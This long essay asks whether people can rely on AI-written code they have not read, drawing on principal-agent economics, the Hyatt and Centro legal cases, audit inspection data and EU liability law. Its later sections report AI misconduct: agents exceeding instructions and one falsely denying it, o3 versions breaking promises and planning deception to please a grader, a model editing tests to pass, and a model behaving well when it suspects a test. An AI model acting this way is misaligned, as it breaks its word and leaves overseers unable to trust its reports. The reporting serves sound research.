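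Con-leche is among the most impressive programs that AI has written and proved correct. It runs faster than the official kernel on Mathlib, and its specification is short enough for an expert to read closely. But the specification requires only that it never accept a proof of a false statement, and a checker that rejected every proof would also meet that requirement. When Sutherland tried to check the Riemann proof with the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean, neither could check it because it used a kind of definition they did not support. He had to build a newer version of con-leche to get a result.

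## How do managers answer for work they could not do themselves?

Managers approve much work that comes with no proof and that they could not have done themselves. Schluntz offered this as his second precedent for relying on unread code. Economists have studied how managers can get good work from people whose effort they can't see, and judges have had to decide what managers owe to others when they sign for that work. Judges expect more of managers than Schluntz's examples suggest.

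### Hidden effort

In economics, the person who wants work done is the principal and the person who does it is the agent. Their interests differ, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs. Their definition, reproduced in TheoryHub's *Agency costs*, adds what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (reassuring the principal, for example with a guarantee), and the "residual loss" that remains because their interests still diverge. A shop owner might buy cameras and ask the manager for a deposit, but some stock would still disappear. Another camera is worth buying only if it costs less than the stock it would save.

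Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out when extra information about an agent is worth having, even if it is imperfect. He explains the model in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The agent chooses a level of effort, e, which the principal cannot observe. The principal sees only the result,

x = e + ε,

where ε stands for luck, such as the weather or an error in measurement. If pay depends on x, the agent has a reason to work hard but also has to bear the luck, and a cautious agent will want higher pay in return.

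Suppose the agent can work either carefully or carelessly. The best contract then depends on the likelihood ratio l(x), which is the probability of the result x after careful work divided by its probability after careless work. If s(x) is the agent's pay and u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, the contract satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ(1 − 1/l(x)),

where λ and μ are positive constants. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, so the left side rises with pay. The agent therefore earns more than a basic amount when the result points to careful work, and less when it points to careless work.

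For example, suppose a careful builder finishes on time in 80 percent of cases and a careless one in 50 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for finishing on time and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 for finishing late. The term in brackets is 0.375 for an on-time finish and −1.5 for a late one. A late finish should change the builder's pay by more, because it is stronger evidence of carelessness than an on-time finish is of care.

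More information improves the contract only if it adds to what the result already shows about the agent's work. Holmström calls this the informativeness principle. If every other builder in town also finished late, a storm may be to blame, so the client should take the other delays into account. But if good locks affect whether burglars get in and not how much they take, an insurer learns nothing more about a customer's locks from the size of the loss. The customer should therefore pay the same fixed sum after any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest.

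The model assumes that the principal can judge the result. A client can see whether a house is finished but not whether the wiring behind the walls is safe. A manager who cannot read code likewise cannot judge much of what a programmer does.

### Paying for what one can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. It opens with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. One geography teacher in South Carolina had improved her rating by giving students the answers to a statewide test.

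Consider a programmer who divides each week between adding features, which the manager can count, and keeping the code easy to change, which the manager cannot measure. Suppose the value of the week to the company is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so that neither is worth anything alone. On a fixed wage, the programmer is willing to work 40 hours and to divide them as the manager asks. An even split gives

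20 × 20 = 400.

Now the manager offers a bonus for each feature. The programmer works 50 hours but spends 45 of them on features, which gives

45 × 5 = 225.

A bonus for features can make a programmer work harder but produce less value for the company. In the simplest version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers care only about their total hours, so even a tiny bonus would lead the programmer to spend every hour on features and none on keeping the code in order, and the week's work would be worth nothing to the company. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even though the manager can count features accurately and the programmer responds strongly to money.

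That result assumes that workers will do a fair amount without a bonus and that the unmeasured part of the job is essential. More generally, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for other parts that compete with it for the worker's time. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest. Where measurement is poor, an employer can use rules instead of rewards, such as limits on what staff do on company time.

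Holmström had met the problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company sent him round its factories to collect data for a computer model that would advise on investment, and their staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the money. He now thinks strong financial incentives inside companies often do harm. His recent example is the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

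Workers on a fixed wage may still have a financial reason to do well, because a good reputation can earn them more later. Holmström showed that reputation fully solves the problem of motivating workers only under certain conditions, according to the economist Kevin Bryan, quoted on the blog Antidismal (2016).

### What each kind of check can find

Pay is only one of the means a manager has. The others differ in the faults they can expose.

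| Means | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lack of skill, before the work starts | Carelessness on a particular job |
| Track record | Faults that came to light in earlier work | Slow or hidden faults, and problems with new kinds of task |
| Outcome measures | Poor results on whatever the manager measures | Everything else, and whether luck was to blame |
| Spot checks | Common faults | Rare faults, including planted ones |
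| Separation of duties | One person's mistake or theft | Collusion, and mistakes that both people make |
| Outside audit | Faults that insiders overlook or conceal | Faults in whatever the auditors did not examine |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, though they give people a reason to take care | Anything that the other checks miss |

Separation of duties means that no one controls a whole decision alone. Fama and Jensen (1983) describe a common form in which some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. They argue that this separation helps organisations survive when decision-makers don't bear most of the financial risk.

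How large a penalty must be to deter careless work depends on how likely other checks are to catch it. If skipping a calculation saves an engineer $1,000 worth of time, and there is a 1 percent chance that anyone will find out, the fine has to exceed $100,000 to outweigh the savings on average. But heavy penalties can encourage people to hide their mistakes.

When a manager signs off on work, other people know whom to blame if it fails. They may also assume that the manager has checked it.

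### An engineer's seal

On 17 July 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the engineers came to approve the walkways.

The walkways hung from the roof, one above the other, at the fourth and second floors. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway and down to the lower one, and each walkway had its own connections to the rods. Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

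The original design resembles two people holding the same rope. In the new one, only the upper person holds the rope, and the other hangs from that person's ankles. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to support both people. In the hotel, the change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Federal investigators found that the connections would have had only 60 percent of the capacity required by the building code under the original design, and had 31 percent as built.

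Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, supervised the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and put his professional seal on the structural drawings. Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design the connections. But his drawings made the connections look finished and left out the loads that Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed that the engineers had designed them. On Hardwig's account, a chain of reliance should end with someone who has the evidence. Here each company relied on the other, and no one had it.

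Several checks could have caught the mistake. A technician at the engineering firm asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also told an architect that the new arrangement was safe, though he had not done the necessary calculations. The firm's own procedures required a detailed check of such connections, and nobody did one.

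During construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the engineers an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that they had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel was finished.

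Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of both men and of their firm. On appeal, the engineers argued that their profession customarily left connections like these to the fabricator. Gillum said he couldn't accept responsibility for drawings by another company's staff, whom he had no authority to direct. The court disagreed, because Missouri law makes engineers who seal any of the plans answer for the whole engineering project unless they expressly disclaim particular documents. It called this responsibility "non-delegable". Gillum had disclaimed nothing, and custom could not override the statute.

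The engineers didn't have to do every calculation themselves. Duncan could have asked Havens to design the connections, as long as he made this clear and gave them the loads, but he and Gillum would still have answered for the design. An engineer may also seal plans that someone else began. In *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously sided with an engineer who had reviewed an architect's plans, changed them to meet the city's requirements and then sealed them.

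The appeal court upheld findings of gross negligence against both men, meaning conscious indifference to a professional duty. It blamed Gillum both for Duncan's failures and for his own, since he had sealed a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had. The judges overturned one finding, about Gillum's statements after the roof collapse, because the board had not included it in the charges. They also said the men would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen.

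Both men were qualified to check the connections, so this was more a case of neglect than of ignorance. The seal made the neglect more dangerous because it gave others reason to think a responsible engineer had checked the connections.

### What the Centro directors had to read

Company directors are often in the position Schluntz had in mind, since few could prepare the accounts they approve. In September 2007 the board of Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres, approved annual accounts for its two listed businesses. The accounts listed about $1.5 billion of one business's short-term debts, and about $500 million of the other's, as long-term. They also omitted guarantees the larger business had since given for about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts. Anyone reading the accounts would have underestimated how much the group might soon have to pay.

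The directors had followed most of the usual procedures. They had an audit committee, assurances from management and clearance from the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). But nobody had told them that Australia had recently changed its rules for classifying debts, and neither management nor PwC told them that someone had found a debt classification error in the preliminary figures. An expert witness with more than 40 years in accounting and auditing testified that non-executive directors would very rarely notice a failure to follow accounting policies.

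In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice Middleton nevertheless found that all seven directors had breached their duties. He called them "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" and did not doubt their honesty. But they knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have known, and the accounts did not match what they knew. The judge held that, before approving accounts, each director must:

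- read them carefully, and understand basic ideas such as the difference between debts due within a year and later ones;
- compare them with what he or she knows, or ought to know, about the company;
- ask about anything that doesn't fit.

Australian law requires directors to form their own opinion of the company's accounts, and they cannot delegate that task to anyone, however competent. They can leave the bookkeeping to others, and they don't have to recalculate the figures or master every accounting standard. They may rely on managers and advisers unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to.

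The Centro directors cited a New Zealand case from the year before, in which the directors of Feltex Carpets had also approved accounts that listed a short-term debt as long-term. The New Zealand judge accepted that the Feltex directors had taken proper steps by relying on specialist advice, and thought it "utterly unrealistic" to expect them to apply complex new accounting standards themselves. Justice Middleton agreed that directors need not do this. In his view, the regulator's demand in the Centro case was easier to meet, because it required directors only to use basic knowledge and what they already knew about their own company.

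The directors also argued that the information about the debts had got lost in a very large set of board papers. According to *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, the court replied that a board controls how much information it receives and may need to allow more time to read it. Volume and complexity might excuse a failure to read less important documents, but not the financial statements.

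The chief executive in Schluntz's example spot-checks the figures he or she understands. An Australian director who did only that would risk breaking the law, because directors have to understand enough to read the accounts as a whole. They can still leave the underlying ledgers to other people.

### Good faith in Delaware, certificates in Washington

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, is more lenient. Under Section 141(e) of its *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. The same protection covers reliance on outside experts, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018)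 calls good faith the most important of these conditions and the trickiest.

Delaware's courts intervene over a lack of care only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do, according to the state's website. Companies may also adopt a rule that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. The state aims to encourage directors to take honest risks for shareholders. Centro's directors might well have escaped personal liability in Delaware, but because they knew about the short-term debts, they would have found it harder to show that they relied on the accounts in good faith.

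In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report personally. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood or omission and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors, and certify that they have evaluated them. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in them. Under section 906, executives who knowingly certify a report that does not comply face up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

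The certificate suits managers who can't check every figure, because much of it concerns how the company checks its figures. An executive who hasn't counted the stock in a warehouse must still have found out whether the company counts it reliably. Australia similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to make a declaration about the accounts before the directors make theirs. Justice Middleton noted that this was meant to make senior managers more accountable without reducing the directors' responsibility.

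### Checking the auditors

All these arrangements give auditors an important role, so it matters how well auditors do their work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

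| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, inspectors found faults in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms, at 66 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

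An audit is deficient when the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the company's accounts, though the accounts may still be correct. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a complete assessment of an audit firm. They are still a reason not to treat an auditor's signature as proof that the accounts are right.

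The sharp improvement in 2025 could reflect better audits or a more lenient regulator. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the four largest firms had a 1 in 14,000 chance of improving this much through random variation. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB had also published a study of the previous year's smaller improvement, but published none this time. The author suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

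The PCAOB's fines also dropped by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Fewer and smaller penalties could result from better audits or weaker enforcement, so anyone who judges an auditor by its inspection results also needs to know whether the inspectors have kept the same standard.

### What a signature commits someone to

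These laws all let people rely on work they did not do, and in most cases could not have done, but they attach similar conditions. The people relying on the work must have good reason to think that whoever did it was competent. They must respond to signs of trouble, and must not vouch for a check when they have no idea whether anyone made it. An earlier Australian judgment, which Justice Middleton quotes, adds that the riskiness of the transaction and the inquiries the director made matter too.

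The laws differ most in what they require the person in charge to do personally. Australian directors must read the accounts and form an opinion. American executives must review the report and evaluate the controls behind it. Delaware directors can do much less if they choose their experts carefully and rely on them honestly. A Missouri engineer can leave the calculations to others but must make sure someone qualified reviews them.

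The rules also differ on whether managers answer for other people's mistakes. Gillum answered for Duncan's failures as well as his own. The Centro directors answered only for their own lack of care, and the judge said that a mere mistake would not have been enough. In Delaware, a director may owe nothing even for carelessness. The criminal penalties under Sarbanes-Oxley apply only to executives who know that a report does not comply.

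Some of these differences make sense given who would suffer from a failure. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, and may want directors to take risks. The guests in the Hyatt's lobby could not limit their exposure to a bad connection, and nobody could compensate the dead. The Missouri court said the care an engineer owes grows with the harm a design could cause.

Duncan would have had trouble under any of these rules. A technician asked him directly about the change of rods, and he was qualified to do the calculation needed to answer.

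## Is a coding model like a compiler, or like an employee?

Schluntz used both compilers and employees as precedents for relying on unread code, but people rely on them for different reasons. A compiler translates a program whose meaning the language standard already defines. An employee has to work out what the manager wants, and can ask questions, explain the result and be fired if it is bad. Coding models share some of these properties but not others.

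### Does it matter that the answers vary?

Vivek Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* compares a language model, which turns English into something like C++ or Java, to a compiler, which turns C++ or Java into machine code. The usual objection is that models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from December 2025, develops this. Compilers preserve a program's meaning while changing its form, but a model will probably write different code each time it gets the same prompt. If asked to "add error handling", it might catch exceptions, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log.

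Trail of Bits then considers a request that seems to leave nothing open, which is to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two functions differ when n is 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary C "int" can hold. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the Python version returns 2,147,483,648. The sum is undefined in C. None of the models caught the difference.

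This example is awkward for the argument from determinism, because three different models gave the same answer. The translation is correct by the standard that CompCert meets, since C allows any result in this case, including Python's. It would be wrong only if the original programmer was relying on what one particular compiler did, such as wrapping round to a negative number. Trail of Bits accepts that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its author expected. The difficulty therefore comes from the source code, which doesn't record that expectation.

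In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar answers the objection by arguing that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unpredictable parts. Threads run in an order nobody can foresee, caches sometimes miss, and a garbage collector, which frees memory a program has finished with, may start at any moment. He thinks developers can manage a model the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and people who check the results.

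However, most of the parts on Haldar's list vary only within known limits. A garbage collector may run at any time, but it must never free memory that the program can still reach. The part most like a coding model is a library that changes unexpectedly when its owners update it, and many teams deal with that by staying on one version.

Isaac Vando makes a similar distinction in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*. He imagines a compiler that assigns values to processor registers at random. It would produce different machine code every time, but its users would lose almost nothing, because the program would still do what they wrote. Making a model deterministic is also easy. Vando switched off a model's randomness, asked it twice for a one-sentence story about a broken robot, and got the same sentence both times. He expects a coding agent built on such a model to have all the usual faults.

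For Vando, the important difference is that programming languages have semantics, rules that determine what each program does, and prompts do not. The Java specification sets out these rules in 892 pages. If a correct Java program misbehaves, the tools contain a mistake that someone can fix, but a model that misreads a prompt may not have broken any rule. Developers could write rules for prompts, but Vando points out that they would then be writing in a programming language again.

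He goes too far in calling determinism completely irrelevant. Wheeler's method of compiling a compiler twice depends on it, and so do reproducible builds. It also matters to anyone who saves a prompt and regenerates the program later, because tests of the old program are only weak evidence about the new one. But a team that keeps the code it has tested doesn't have this problem, even if the process that generated the code was random.

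### What a prompt leaves open

Suppose someone asks for "a Python function that returns the largest value in a mixed list", meaning a list that can contain text as well as numbers. Both of these programs satisfy the request:

```python
def largest_a(items):
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, (int, float)))

def largest_b(items):
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, int))
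```

The function largest_a compares all the numbers in the list, while largest_b compares only the whole numbers. Given "blue", 3 and 7, both return 7. Given "blue", 3 and 7.5, largest_a returns 7.5 and largest_b returns 3. Neither program has a bug, and only the person who asked can say which one is right.

A compiler has to make choices too, but the language standard limits them. A programmer can look up what the compiler may decide and write the program so that those decisions don't matter. Nothing limits a model's choices in this way when it works from a prompt. It has to decide how to store the data, what to do with strange inputs, how to report errors and how carefully to guard against attackers. Users may not learn of a decision until it causes trouble. Even a model that never made a mistake would have to make these choices, and could make ones its user didn't want.

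People can close some of the gaps by writing longer prompts. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* starts with the prompt "build me a login page". Someone might add that the button should be blue, then which blue, then that users must confirm their identity in a second way, which could be a hardware key, a fingerprint or a code sent by email. Conventions save effort because models are trained on many ordinary login pages. But anyone who wants something unusual has to supply the missing detail in the prompt, the tests or the code.

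If a vague request produces varied answers, a developer could ask ten times and notice the disagreement. Some tools do this and then ask the user about the differences. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the idea on three models from 2025. They asked for each program ten times and ran all ten versions on the same inputs.

The mixed list was one of the paper's cases and came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returned the largest number, but the problem's tests required the largest whole number. On 10 to 16 percent of the original MBPP problems, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. On versions that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the figure was 23 to 55 percent.

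Making a model more deterministic made this worse. When the researchers reduced the randomness of GPT-4.1-mini, the share of MBPP problems with ten identical wrong answers rose from 11 to 15 percent. So making the model more like a compiler in this way also removed some of the signs that a request was unclear. Asking more often helps, but by the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 attempts to be 95 percent confident of seeing a reading that appears at least once in 100. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, those attempts would have cost about a dollar for each of these short functions.

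These models are now old, and the test was harsh, since a human programmer who read "largest value" as "largest number" would have failed it too, though a human might have asked what was meant. Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks the user a question whenever the programs disagree. With GPT-4.1-mini, the tool raised the success rate on the ambiguous problems from 36 to 51 percent, compared with 76 percent on the original wording. On 23 percent of the ambiguous problems, it returned a wrong program without asking.

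### Which text is the source?

FORTRAN programmers kept their source code and could discard the compiled code. Teams that use coding models usually keep the generated code and discard the prompt. This makes sense, because only the code records how the model filled the gaps in the prompt. But it means that people or other agents will have to maintain the model's output, unlike a compiler's.

If a team kept only the prompt and asked each new model to write the program afresh, the program could get worse. Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models supplied 41 percent of the requirements that a prompt left out. Prompts with such gaps were also twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 percent.

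Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks argues in *I still care about the code* (2025) that models are "inferrers", not compilers. She thinks that restricting a model enough to make it predictable might remove what makes it useful. She therefore judges each use of a model by its risk, which depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and how likely someone is to catch it. She suggests that developers imagine being on call for the application at night, then ask when they would deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. At a minimum, she wants to keep track of the test code herself.

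The compiler comparison works best when the model's input is already an exact program and something else checks the output. That was the case for Trivet, where Lean checked each proof about a change to existing code. Trail of Bits also wants tools that can prove a model's changes preserve the intended behaviour. Until such tools exist, it advises developers to treat a model's output like code from a junior developer who is new to the project.

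### Delegating to a model

Trail of Bits had in mind a crash in Vendetect, its plagiarism detector. A developer who suspected that someone had copied his code ran the tool, and when it crashed he asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a Python program's memory, and submitted a long and confident correction. Vendetect's author, who hadn't looked at the function for months, found the explanation plausible, and the crash no longer occurred.

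But Vendetect now reported nothing, and its tests failed. The function had never been dangerous, because its inputs kept it from calling itself more than a few times. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in the case of one letter, which a Mac treats as the same name by default.

A new employee could easily make the same mistake. The employer would then have several ways to reduce the chance of it happening again, but not all of them work on a model.

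Employees care about their reputation because they will want a promotion or another job. A model has no career to protect, but its maker has a reputation, and so has a reason to improve models that embarrass its customers. Users can penalise a model only indirectly, by no longer paying for it, and nothing that happens to one copy deters the others. The maker usually has to retrain the model to make a lasting change to its behaviour.

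Employees can also ask what an instruction means, and a good one knows when to ask. Coding agents can ask too, particularly if a developer tells them to ask questions before they start. But Richter and Papadakis's results suggest that a model may give no sign of doubt precisely when it has settled on the wrong reading. Long-serving employees also know a lot that nobody writes down, such as which customer complains about every change. An agent has only what it can find in the files and what someone tells it.

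An employee will usually have much the same character next month, while a new version of a model may behave differently. But each version is steadier than a person in other ways, since it doesn't get tired, bored or angry with its manager. Copies of one version also tend to share the same habits, which makes those habits easier to study but means that a bad one can turn up in a thousand projects at once.

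Managers rely most on honest reports. Duncan's colleagues could have prevented the Hyatt disaster if he had told them he had not done the calculation. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had gone beyond their instructions, and one of them then falsely denied it. Individual cases don't establish how common such behaviour is or what causes it, but researchers have begun to study one possible cause in training.

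### Pleasing the grader

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. These two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The difference appears only when the grader rewards something else, much as a bonus for adding features shows whether a programmer will neglect everything else.

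Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, about what different people and systems prefer.
2. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse.
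3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote code in a given style.

The documents never described how a model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The documents also had to state opposite preferences for the grader and the users, because in early trials that mentioned only one party, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

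If R is how often a copy behaves in a certain way, the influence of the grader is

R(when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − R(when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To test the method, the researchers first trained models to please a chosen party, and the method identified that party in most cases. It was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

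They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

In one set of tasks, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

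| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore kept its promise more reliably than the early one when the documents said that honesty earned the reward, and broke it far more often when they said the opposite. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then planned the deception because passing tests usually earned a good grade. A second set of tasks, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

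The researchers also tested a model that had learned to pass coding tests by editing them. On one choice of coding style, the grader's influence was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects will be rewarded, but it comes from one training run of one family of models. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they provide little evidence of how often a released model would break a promise. Most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured.

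If a released model behaved like the late version, its good record would mean less than an employee's. Plenty of employees also work harder on whatever their manager measures, but most would feel some obligation to keep their word. The model's record might show only that its graders had been rewarding honesty.

### A test nobody can give to people

The experiment also illustrates the best reply to these worries: people can test models far more thoroughly than they can test one another. A manager cannot copy an employee, give the two copies opposite beliefs about the bonus scheme and see which one lies. With a model that keeps no memory of earlier attempts, a developer can repeat the same task thousands of times, planting a faulty test or a tempting shortcut in each. If every report were honest, the rule of three would then give evidence that dishonest reports are rare for that version of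 the model and that kind of task.

But an employee who notices the inspector may behave well only until the inspector leaves, and models can sometimes do this too. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and submitting the code the user would prefer. They are unsure whether their method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

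Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that nobody can inspect everything agents produce. They want developers to examine the evidence for relying on the code instead, such as how it meets the requirements, what the agent assumed and where it was uncertain. That would suit a busy manager, but if the agent supplies this evidence itself and has learned to please its grader, it might make the code look more reliable than it is. Developers would be safer with evidence that the agent can't alter, such as a log from a separate system that ran the tests.

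The employee comparison is therefore more useful in practice than the compiler comparison, because it leads people to give clear instructions and check the results. But it suggests the wrong reasons to expect good work. A manager who relies on an employee's conscience or fear of dismissal needs to rely on tests instead when a model does the work.

### Who answers when the code fails?

When an employee's mistake injures a customer, the employer usually has to pay. A model can't pay anyone, so the law has to specify which people or companies must. In the European Union, new liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

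The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The software's developer counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's software. To hold the manufacturer liable, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

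This differs from the rules for the Hyatt engineers and the Centro directors, whose cases depended on what they had failed to do. Under the directive, a company can't escape liability by showing that it managed its coding agents carefully. It does have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available anywhere at the time could not have revealed the defect. What the company itself knew doesn't matter, so leaving its code unread doesn't help its defence.

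The directive also helps people who can't explain what went wrong inside a complicated product. If the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, a court should presume it once the claimant shows it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.

However, the directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| What a faulty program does | Does the directive cover it? |
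|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong dose | Yes, as personal injury |
| Destroys a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, as loss of private data |
| Destroys a company's records | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Charges a customer twice | No, because the customer loses only money |
| Leaks card numbers | No, though data protection law may apply |

Contracts and laws determine who bears the remaining losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's clients bear any losses the bank's AI agent causes.

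It is less clear when an injured person could claim against the company that made the coding model. The model is software, and therefore a product. But a coding model supplies source code, and the directive classes "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product. Courts may have to decide whether a defect in the finished program can count as a defect in the model that wrote it. The company that sold the program would be liable either way.

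Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and as of June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this leaves, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. Lawmakers disagreed in October about whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

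Contributors to Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. A human must sign, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that looks for bugs must state what it couldn't build or test, and must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

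It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, where human accountability was non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, did not commit to enforcing it. The rule would be hard to enforce because a signature, like an engineer's seal in Kansas City, looks the same whether or not the signer has read what they signed.

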